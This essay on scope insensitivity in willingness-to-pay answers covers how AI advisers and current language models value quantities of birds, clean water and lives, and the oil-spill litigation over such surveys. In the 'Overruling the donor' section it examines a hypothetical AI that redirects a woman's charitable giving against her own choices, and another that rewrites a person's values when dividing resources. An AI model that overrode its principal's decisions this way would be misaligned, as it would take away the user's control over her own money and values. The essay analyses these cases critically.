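An AI that acts for people like Ellen needs a policy for flat answers, even if no procedure can show that it is right. The table shows five policies applied to the choice between saving 2,000 birds for $5 and 200,000 for $60.

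| Policy | Value of 2,000 birds | Value of 200,000 birds | Programme it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always linear, from her $80 answer | $80 | $8,000 | Large |
| Always linear, from her $88 answer | $0.88 | $88 | Large |
| Always expressive | $80 | $88 | Small |
| Reflective endorsement, if she stands by her side-by-side answers | $20 | $150 | Large |
| Separate gesture and outcome, from her separate answers | $79.92 + $0.08 | $79.92 + $8.08 | Small |
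| By role, as a personal gift | $80 | $88 | Small |
| By role, as public spending | In proportion to the number | In proportion to the number | Large |

The best argument for an **always linear** policy is that each duck has as much to lose as any other. The policy also makes it harder to sway the AI by dividing a programme into parts. But someone has to choose the price per bird. The large programme wins whichever of Ellen's answers sets the price, but if the $88 answer sets it, the small programme is worth less than $5. The policy would also misinterpret real gestures, such as laying a wreath at a war memorial.

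An **always expressive** policy takes Ellen at her word, so nobody has to decide which of her feelings are errors. But it preserves her errors along with her values. It selects the small programme, which saves her $55 but lets 198,000 more birds die. Worse, a programme that saved 20 birds for $1 would rank above both, since she would get almost all the value of the gesture for less money.

**Reflective endorsement.** Under this policy, the AI shows Ellen her answers and the arguments on both sides, then follows whatever she stands by. It can treat her differently from another shopper who wrote the same figures for different reasons, which the first two policies can't do. If she stands by $20 and $150, the AI favours the large programme, and if she returns to $80 and $88, it favours the small one. But reflection takes time, its result may depend on the order in which the arguments are presented,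 and most people will never do it. An AI that instead predicts what people would conclude has to choose that order for them.

**Separate gesture and outcome.** The AI could count Ellen's gesture once and add a fixed value for each bird. This respects both motives, but the two amounts are hard to find. The extra 198,000 birds cost $55, so the large programme is better only if she values each bird at more than about 0.028 cents. Her answers imply a value of 0.004 cents when she judged the programmes separately and about 0.066 cents when she judged them side by side. The gesture may also mean less to her once she can see both programmes.

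The reading could depend on the person's role. Ellen may give her own money to whichever programme means more to her, but an official who spends public money on saving others' lives should count every life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal supports this kind of division. Dale and Saad also suggest that it may be fine to align a personal assistant with its owner's preferences if the assistant can significantly affect only the owner, while a system that could shape humanity's future shouldn't depend on one person's whims. Someone still has to decide which role applies. The netting rule in the bird survey sounds like public spending, but households would have paid for it themselves. And an official who counts every bird equally still needs a price per bird to compare spending on ducks with spending on hospitals.

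The best approach is probably to choose the reading by role first, and to use reflective endorsement for personal gifts. If Ellen asks an AI where to send $80 of her own, it should show her both programmes, tell her how many birds each would save, and let her choose. If it is advising a government on the oil ponds, it should value the birds in proportion to their number, state the price per bird, and show how the recommendation would change at other prices.

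One reason to prefer this approach is that one possible mistake is worse than the other. If an official mistakes Ellen's gesture for an error, she pays $55 more than she wanted to, whereas if the official mistakes her error for a gesture, 198,000 birds die that she would have paid to save. But this comparison assumes that the number of birds matters, so it won't persuade someone who believes the number doesn't matter.

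## How do current language models respond to quantity?

People already ask chatbots how much to give to charity and how to vote on local taxes, so the underlying language models either reproduce flat valuations or depart from them, whether or not their developers chose a policy. Suppose a model recommends giving $50 to save 2,000 birds. If it also recommends $50 for 200,000 birds, it has reproduced the flat answers that people give. If it recommends $5,000, it has in effect applied the linear repair by scaling the amount with the number of birds.

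Some software also uses language models to estimate what a person values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that ask a model what someone would pay for various items, fit a utility function to the answers, and act on it. This works only if the answers are consistent. If a model estimates that someone would pay $300 for one flight and $220 for another, it should also estimate that $80 would compensate them for switching to the worse one. Ford and colleagues tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. If models are no better with birds, an agent might choose the small programme or the large one depending on how it phrased the question.

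### Advising a household on clean water

Alexander and Kling tested scope sensitivity directly in September 2026, using the survey in which Americans would pay no more to clean up a whole region than to clean up their own watershed. They gave it to three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI. In each prompt, they told the model that it was advising a household of four on a referendum. The model could reason at any length but had to end with a yes or no vote.

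The nine scenarios combined the survey's three improvements in water quality with its three areas (own watershed, distant watershed and whole region). Alexander and Kling posed each scenario with ten yearly taxes, from $20 to $3,000, and three household incomes. They repeated every question ten times, which produced 16,200 votes. They defined a model's WTP as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes.

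Two of the models barely responded to price. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that price. We can't learn much about scope from a model that votes yes at every price. These votes may not reflect a valuation at all, because Haiku typically answered between $575 and $1,650 when the researchers asked for the highest tax worth paying.

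The other four models did better. They always valued a household's own watershed above a distant one, and never valued a bigger improvement below a smaller one. The hardest test was to value the whole region at least as highly as the local watershed it contains. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models in the study, passed every comparison that the researchers could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the local watershed in five of eight comparisons. GPT-4o's failures could be chance, but one of Sonnet 4.5's is hard to attribute to chance. For a household earning $35,000, a curve fitted to its votes gave a value of $1,620 for one improvement in the local watershed and $919 for the same improvement across the whole region.

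The responses of the two models that passed were still far from proportional. The next table gives the fitted estimates for a household earning $75,000. The scope elasticities are based on the region being about 25 times larger. The table leaves out Terra's answers for Level 2, which were above the highest tax in the survey.

| Model and improvement | Own watershed | Whole region | Scope elasticity |
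|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, every area improves by one level | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| Sonnet 5, every area reaches at least Level 3 | $1,220 | $1,058 | −0.04 |
| Sonnet 5, every area reaches at least Level 2 | $1,808 | $1,753 | −0.01 |
| Terra, every area improves by one level | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| Terra, every area reaches at least Level 3 | $1,184 | $1,747 | 0.12 |

Sonnet 5's estimates for the region are slightly lower in two rows, though the differences could be due to chance. On these figures, the models respond to area only a little more than people did, but they respond much more to income. Both models at least doubled their valuations for a household earning $75,000 rather than $35,000, which is about twice the income. Making the area 25 times larger never raised their valuations by as much as half.

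We shouldn't expect proportional answers. Twenty-five times $1,155 is nearly $29,000 a year, more than a third of the household's income, and no sensible adviser would recommend paying that for cleaner rivers. The highest tax in the survey was also only $3,000. A model that would rate the regional plan as doing 25 times as much good might still vote against a large tax because the household can't afford it. To test this, researchers would have to ask separately how much good each plan does.

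The models' valuations are also too high. Sonnet 5's estimates average about four times what people said they would pay, and Terra's average about six times. A household that voted according to these estimates would support taxes that most people in its position would reject.

### When is a low valuation a mistake?

Alexander and Kling argue that failing a scope test is worse for an adviser than for a survey respondent. A person who offers less for the whole region than for part of it may just have limited attention. But an adviser who recommends paying less for a larger plan that includes everything in the smaller one has made an error.

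This is convincing if the household would welcome clean water elsewhere, or at least not mind it. It is less convincing when more of something might be unwelcome, as with the 800 wolves in Wisconsin. Someone might also reasonably give a lower figure because they think a government could clean up one watershed but would fail with a region 25 times as large. Before calling Sonnet 4.5's low valuation an error, we would want to read the reasoning that came before its votes.

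The argument also doesn't apply to advice that recommends the same amount whatever the quantity. The test requires only that the larger plan be worth at least as much as the smaller one, so an adviser who recommended $80 for 2,000 birds would pass by recommending either $80 or $8,000 for 200,000. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, reduced for distant places. That rule would give the same figure for a household's own watershed and for the whole surrounding region, which is close to what Sonnet 5 did.

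So passing shows that a model's answers are coherent in certain ways, but Alexander and Kling are clear that this doesn't make them correct. Nor can passing show whether the expressive reading or the linear repair is right, because a consistent follower of either would pass. The prompts also gave the household's size and income but not what it cared about, so the models had to make an assumption where a human adviser could have asked whether the family wanted to improve as many rivers as possible or to support clean water in general.

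### How good would it feel to win 20 pence?

Models' answers can be very flat when they judge one amount at a time. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between 20 pence and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They make no claim that the models feel anything. They fitted the ratings with a power function:

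rating = β × amount^ρ

The exponent ρ is the scope elasticity of the rating. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.37 across the nine models with ordinary chatbot training. Sixty times as much money therefore raised the rating by about 4 per cent for the model with the lowest exponent and multiplied it by about 4.5 for the model with the highest.

Marks and Vollberg then let two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, compare amounts. In one version, each prompt included the model's earlier ratings. In another, the model rated all the amounts in a single list. They also repeated the experiment with percentage gains and losses on a stock.

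| Exponents for the two models | Each amount alone | Earlier ratings in view | All amounts in one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning or losing a bet | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| Stock going up or down | 0.26 to 0.43 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

This looks like the difference between separate and joint evaluation in people, but much larger. Part of the change may come from the format, since anyone rating a list of forty amounts on a fixed scale would be inclined to spread the ratings out evenly. The format can't explain all of the change, because ratings also rose more steeply with the amount when the model still gave them one at a time.

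The fixed scale probably also made the separate ratings rise less with the size of the gain. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £2 or less at 76 per cent of the top score on average, which left little room to rate larger gains higher. Answers in dollars to the questions about birds have no upper limit.

The flat ratings also didn't carry over to decisions. Given a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, five of the same nine models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it was worth more on average. A model can apparently rate 20 pence almost as highly as £12 and still choose sensibly between them. If the same is true of rescuing birds, we would learn little about which rescue a model would choose by asking it how important each one is.

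### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), the best-known attempt to measure how models trade off quantities, reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers inferred this ratio from the model's stated preferences between many pairs of outcomes, rather than asking for it directly.

They first assigned each outcome a utility, so that a bigger gap between two utilities meant that the model chose the better outcome more consistently. They then fitted a curve for each kind of life, where N is the number of lives:

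U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Taken literally, the curve implies that the model would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either one person or 10,000. But the utilities depend on how consistently the model chooses. The curve may mean only that the model distinguishes 100 from 1,000 as reliably as 10 from 100, not that it values each additional life less.

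The response to number also affects the exchange rate. If the curves for two countries have the same slope, a, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is:

N = exp((b for Japan − b for the United States) ÷ a)

Suppose the two values of b differ by 0.46. One Japanese life then equals about ten American lives if a is 0.2, but only about three if a is 0.4. A mild preference between countries therefore produces a lopsided exchange rate when the model responds weakly to numbers. Similarly, a person who offered $80 for any number of ducks and $88 for any number of geese would appear to think that no number of ducks was worth one goose.

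The wording may also matter. The prompts asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer, without saying that choosing one group meant letting the other die.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities barely changed when they translated or rephrased the questions. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a more realistic change by asking five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, but for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these tasks and a plain question was 2.47 times the lowest.

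In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models prefer an outcome more as it gets better. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best. When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one, but this held across all seven versions in only about 60 per cent of cases. The standard is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. Still, the models could evidently recognise an improvement in a direct comparison and fail to account for it when they compared each version with something else.

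Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes that could improve only in quantity, so their results don't show how models respond to the number of lives or birds.

### Nobody seems to have asked about the ducks

No published study appears to have given the bird survey to the models of 2026. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with animals. It had nine models direct tractors through a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or use extra fuel to go around. The share of animals killed ranged from 0.4 to 98.8 per cent across models, and every model killed wild animals more often than farmed ones.

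This experiment varies the price of sparing an animal but not the number of animals. Each decision concerns one animal, so if a model always swerves, the total price rises in proportion to the number of animals it meets. The same model might still recommend the same sum however many animals there were if someone asked about them all at once.

Models also may not act on the preferences they state. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that utilities fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94 per cent of their further choices between outcomes, but it also found a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour.

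The way researchers present a number can also affect how models respond to it. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models decided whether to sacrifice some people to save others. When GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL-8B read the case as text, their choices depended on how many people would be saved for each one lost, but this ratio hardly mattered when they saw the case as an image. A model that misread the image would behave the same way, so the result may not be comparable to a person picturing one oily duck and forgetting the rest.

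A good test of the bird question would ask a model about each number separately and then about all of them together. It should use a different species and different numbers, because the original survey is famous and the model may recognise it. Most importantly, it should tell the model what the household wants. The model's valuations should rise steeply with the number if the household wants to save as many birds as it can, but stay flat if the household wants to take a stand for wildlife and says the number doesn't matter.

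Researchers could also leave out what the household wants, to see which reading a model uses by default. That would be useful to know about a system that advises millions of people, but it wouldn't be evidence that the reading is correct, because models learn from what people write. That writing includes both essays that call flat answers a bias and many appeals built around a single suffering animal.

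## Who gains and who loses under each reading?

Oil companies have stood to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on how people interpret survey answers. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The State of Alaska and the US government claimed compensation from Exxon for the damage to nature. A federal court ruled that year that nonuse value counts towards such claims. Only a survey could measure that value, so the amount Exxon would owe depended on whether people trusted the survey results.

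### Thirty dollars a household

Alaska hired economists and survey researchers to estimate the loss in dollars. Interviewers asked people whether they would vote for a one-time tax to fund escort ships that would prevent another such spill. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) explains that the survey described the damage using the lowest current scientific estimates, because Exxon's lawyers could have attacked an overstatement. The researchers also left out pictures of oiled birds and counted "don't know" as a vote against the tax.

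The median household would pay about $30, or $2.8 billion across all English-speaking households. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) later used the mean and got $4.87 billion with one method and $7.19 billion with another. All three totals come from the same interviews, so using the mean instead of the median raised the total by up to $4.4 billion.

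Exxon settled in October 1991. According to the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's *Settlement*, the terms were $900 million in civil payments over ten years, $100 million in restitution and a $150 million fine, of which the court forgave $125 million. Alaska's economists did not finish their report until November 1992, but the survey began in January 1991, and Carson says the state shared the results with Exxon before the settlement. He values the settlement at about $3 billion, close to the survey's estimate, but that includes roughly $2 billion Exxon spent on response and restoration. The compensation itself was just over a third of the estimate.

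*Fraught with Controversy* (Maas and Svorenčík, 2017) describes how Exxon attacked the survey method rather than commissioning a lower estimate of its own. If a court had thrown out the survey, only much smaller losses would have counted, such as the $4 million of lost recreation. Exxon therefore needed the court to conclude that the answers measured nothing, which didn't require adopting either reading of flat answers. An experiment in which people ignored the number of birds was useful evidence for that conclusion.

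### Did Exxon influence the bird study?

Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, writes in its second edition that the team prepared it "in anticipation of litigation". They wanted an experiment simple enough to explain to a judge or jury. He says Exxon did not influence how the team conducted the research, and that they chose their lines of investigation "without any pressure or guidance from Exxon".

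William Desvousges gives a slightly different account in the same book. Exxon sent its economists a list of research ideas it was interested in funding, and the team proposed the bird study in response. The setting came from a newspaper article reporting that more birds had died in waste-oil ponds than in the Exxon Valdez spill. In a paragraph thanking Exxon for its support, Desvousges credits three people with "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research".

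These accounts are compatible if the team was free to ignore the guidance. Desvousges and colleagues also published their questionnaires and described which answers they had dropped, which is how critics found the problems with their work. But a company can influence a debate without interfering in any study, by paying only for research into the weaknesses of surveys. The results can be honest and still leave out the strengths of surveys.

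### The same fight in the Gulf of Mexico

In 2010 a blowout at BP's Deepwater Horizon rig released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, and the state and federal governments commissioned another survey. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) describes the results, which Richard Bishop, Richard Carson and other economists published that year. They interviewed 3,656 adults face to face and found that the average household would pay at least $153 in a one-time tax to prevent a repeat of the damage, or $17.2 billion in total.

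The economists told some people only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about the harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The first group would pay at least $136, less than the second group, so the survey passed its scope test. But a bill based on the shorter list would have been $15.3 billion, only 11 per cent lower than one based on the full list. We can't say what a proportional response would have been, because there is no common unit for marshes and dolphins.

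BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The governments had the survey's estimates by then, but the details of the negotiations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the survey made.

BP also paid for research critical of such surveys. According to *They doth protest too much, methinks* (Whitehead, 2024), BP funding supported *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015), in which respondents offered three times as much for the parts of a clean-up as for the whole. That article became a chapter in a 2017 book funded by BP. The book's last chapter, *Legal obstacles for contingent valuation methods* (2017), argues that courts have not accepted these surveys and are unlikely to. *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (Whitehead, 2024) replies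 that abandoning the method "will only benefit oil companies and other business firms" that damage the environment and want to avoid paying in full.

### One set of answers, four bills

Suppose a court used the bird survey to decide what an oil company owed for a year of bird deaths, and that 100 million households valued the birds as the shoppers did. The table below shows the company's bill under four interpretations. The last uses the gesture model, in which nearly all of each payment is for standing up for wildlife and only a few cents or dollars are for the birds.

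| Interpretation | Bill for 2,000 birds | Bill for 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as given | $8.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Linear, scaled up from the $80 answer | $8.0 billion | $800 billion |
| Linear, scaled down from the $88 answer | $88 million | $8.8 billion |
| Gesture left out, birds only | $8 million | $808 million |

Neither side would always want the linear repair. If a company killed 2,000 birds and the court scaled down from the survey answer for 200,000, its bill would fall by 99 per cent. If a company killed 200,000 and the court scaled up from the answer for 2,000, the bill would ruin it. The number of birds chosen for the survey can therefore affect the bill more than the argument over whether value is linear.

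The expressive reading doesn't consistently favour one side either. If the court treats the whole payment as compensation, the company owes $8.0 billion even for a small spill. But its lawyers could argue that damages should pay for lost birds, not for households' wish to take a stand. If the court agreed, damages for 2,000 birds would fall to $8 million. Economists who think motives are irrelevant, which Carson describes as respecting consumer sovereignty, would count the whole payment.

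The bills also affect how careful companies are. If the court uses the answers as given, a company has a very strong reason to prevent any spill, but once 2,000 birds have died, another 198,000 deaths add only $0.8 billion to its bill. Under the linear repair, each bird the company saves reduces the bill by the same amount, so it has a steady reason to contain the oil.

### What the birds get

US law requires governments to spend the damages they recover on restoring what the spill harmed or acquiring something similar, not on paying the households surveyed. Wildlife therefore gains from whichever interpretation produces the larger bill.

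Preventing spills helps more. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the US Coast Guard introduced a programme much like the one described in Alaska's survey. By 2012, according to Carson, escort tugs had taken control of a tanker in Prince William Sound four times. The first time, the tanker was about 100 feet from the rocks when its escort pushed it away. Carson and colleagues note that oil consumers across the United States pay for the programme through higher prices.

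A low price per bird can hurt small populations when the government decides whether to fund a rescue, even if the policy was meant to make every bird count. If officials scale down from the $88 answer, for example, they will reject a rescue of 2,000 birds that costs each household a dollar.

### A small flood and a large one

People in large disasters lose the most when donors give the same amount regardless of the number of victims. Imagine that one flood leaves 1,000 people homeless and another leaves 100,000. If a million donors give $20 to each appeal, each appeal raises $20 million, or $20,000 for each victim of the small flood and $200 for each victim of the large one.

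If the donors gave the same total but divided it equally among all the victims, everyone would get $396. Each victim of the large flood would get nearly twice as much as before, and each victim of the small flood would lose 98 per cent. But the large flood has a hundred times as many victims, and an extra $196 probably matters more to someone who has $200 than to someone who has $20,000.

Valuing each person equally can still mean spending more on some people than on others. If rescuers could save the victims of the small flood cheaply, a donor who wanted to save as many people as possible would start there. Small causes lose under this approach when their main advantage is a moving story, but not when they achieve a lot with each dollar.

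Suppose one charity prevents a death for every $5,000 it receives and another for every $50,000. A donor who values each life equally has a strong reason to choose the first. If most donors give $50 to whichever appeal moves them, the first charity gets little reward for being ten times as effective, and both have a reason to spend money on better photographs for their appeals. Under the expressive reading, donors can still choose the more effective of two charities that stand for the same thing, but they have less reason to find out which one it is.

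Under the symbolic reading, charities have a reason to divide up their work, because donors who make a new gesture for every appeal will give more in total to ten appeals for one pond each than to a single appeal for all ten.

### Overruling the donor

Suppose a woman gives $50 a year to each of ten charities, including the hospice where her father died. An AI that manages her giving decides that she has overlooked how many lives each charity saves, and sends all $500 to the one that saves the most. Her total giving stays the same, and many more people may live. If she cares mainly about saving lives and hadn't compared the charities, the AI has helped her do what she wanted.

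If she gives to the hospice out of gratitude, the AI has redirected her money to somebody else's purpose, even though it does more good there. The hospice loses too, and it may have relied on small, loyal donors. An AI that never questions her choices avoids this mistake, but then her money doesn't reach people whose lives she would have wanted to save.

The people who nearly received the donor's money can't object, because they don't know about it. The donor can complain, change her settings or switch to another AI. A company that sells such an AI therefore has a commercial reason to leave donors' habits alone, whether or not the donors would endorse them on reflection.

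### When one person has enough

The stakes are larger if an AI uses people's idealized values to divide resources among them. Imagine that it has 1,000 units to divide between Anna and Ben. Anna wants there to be a place where wild birds are safe, and a reserve that costs 10 units would satisfy her completely. Ben wants as many happy people as possible, so the last unit is worth as much to him as the first. If Anna gets x units and Ben gets y, we can score how satisfied they are from 0 to 1:

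Anna's score = x ÷ 10, up to a maximum of 1

Ben's score = y ÷ 1,000

Anna's value is satiable and Ben's is linear, so the AI can satisfy her fully and him almost fully by giving Anna 10 units and Ben 990. If the AI decides that Anna's contentment with one reserve is scope insensitivity, it might replace her value with a wish for as many reserves as possible. Her score would then be x ÷ 1,000, where x is the number of units she receives, and every unit she gained would be one that Ben lost.

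| Anna's units / Ben's units | Anna's original value | Anna's value rewritten as linear | Ben's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 990 | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| 500 / 500 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 990 / 10 | 100% | 99% | 1% |

The outcome depends on the rule the AI uses to divide the units. One standard bargaining rule multiplies the two scores and picks the division with the highest product. Under this rule, Anna gets 10 units with her original value and 500 with the rewritten one. Ben loses 490 units because the AI corrected Anna's value, and Anna gains nothing by her original standard.

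A rule that adds the scores together could be much worse for Anna. Before the rewriting, it would give her the 10 units, because each raises her score a hundred times as much as it would raise Ben's. After the rewriting, a unit is worth the same to both. If the AI then gave Ben's score even 1 per cent more weight, he would get all 1,000 units and Anna would lose the one reserve she wanted.

The opposite mistake also does harm. Suppose Anna really does want to protect as many birds as possible, but the AI takes her flat answers as a sign that she is easily satisfied. It gives her 10 units and counts her as fully satisfied, though she has only 1 per cent of what she wants. Ben clearly gains from this mistake. He would want the AI to correct Anna only if the correction made her share his goal, since they could then spend everything on it.

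Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use a similar division in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They imagine artificial minds far better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing. Giving these minds 99.99 per cent of all resources would be almost the best outcome for someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible. Humans might still do very well with the remaining 0.01 per cent, because the total would be so much larger than what they have today. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write in their *Better Futures* essays (2025) that trades between people with different values could give each side much of what it wants, but they worry that some people would use threats to get a better deal.

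Not all satiable values are this easy to combine. Two people who each want only one valley are still rivals if they want the same valley. Expressive values can also burden other people when satisfying them takes a ban rather than a wreath or a donation. If Anna opposes destroying wild places anywhere, one reserve won't satisfy her, and Ben may have to leave most of his 990 units untouched.

Even when everyone is satisfied, the division may be very unequal. Suppose 90 people like Anna and ten like Ben share 100,000 units. The Annas take 900 units in total and the Bens take the other 99,100, so each Ben has nearly a thousand times as much as each Anna. The Annas may not mind if all they want is their reserves, but they should mind if the Bens can use their wealth to take the reserves away.

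### Almost everyone had a client

In the dispute over oil spills, dismissing arguments for a reading because of who benefits from it would rule out nearly everyone involved. Carson lists Peter Diamond, Daniel Kahneman and Daniel McFadden among those who testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies before the government panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Carson worked for Alaska. The panel's two leaders also had connections to opposite sides. Desvousges counts Arrow among Exxon's economists, and Solow had advised Alaska's survey team.

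Boyle's career shows how hard it is to sort these people into camps. Government lawyers hired him after the Exxon Valdez spill, while Exxon's lawyers hired another economist, Gardner Brown. Each preferred to work for the other side, so the lawyers agreed to swap them. Boyle then worked on the bird study for Exxon, and more than twenty years later he helped run the governments' survey of the Gulf spill.

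People with an interest in the outcome can still be right, and readers can check their statistics without knowing who paid them. Whitehead, who worked for Florida on its claim against BP, published a criticism of the adding-up test by Desvousges, Mathews and Train. They replied that he had mistakenly checked whether two margins of error overlapped instead of testing the difference directly. Whitehead accepts the correction and calls the mistake embarrassing, but says his conclusions still hold.

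The argument that a hundred small programmes should not be worth ninety times as much as one large programme is equally good or bad whether Exxon or a bird charity makes it. Funding matters more when we have to take someone's word for something, such as how many surveys they ran before publishing one. Whitehead remembers that some of the researchers Exxon funded seemed fairly optimistic about the method before the spill and were extremely negative afterwards. The evidence or their client may have changed their minds, and an outsider can't tell which from their conclusions alone.

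People with a stake in a result don't always choose the methods that favor it. Alaska wanted a large settlement, but its economists chose cautious methods because they expected hostile lawyers to examine every step.

### Who gets to choose the reading?

Both oil cases ended in settlements, so no judge had to decide what flat answers mean. The economists who designed the surveys had already made many of the choices, including how much damage to describe and which average to use. An AI's developers would make similar choices. If they tell it to treat flat answers as errors, or train it on data in which people always do, they choose a reading for users who may never have heard of the question.

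Donors can reasonably choose how to interpret their own gifts, but they have a weaker claim to decide how public spending is judged, because other people pay the taxes and suffer harms such as floods. Future people and birds can't take part in the decision, so somebody has to represent them, and that person will have views about whether the number affected matters.

As a safeguard, Congress or a regulator could decide how to scale survey answers before the next spill. No company would yet know whether it will be responsible for 2,000 dead birds or 200,000, so none could tell which rule would favour it. Researchers could also ask about several numbers of birds and publish the bill that each answer implies. A judge could then see that the same 2,000 birds might be valued at $88 million or $8.0 billion, depending on how the answers are scaled.
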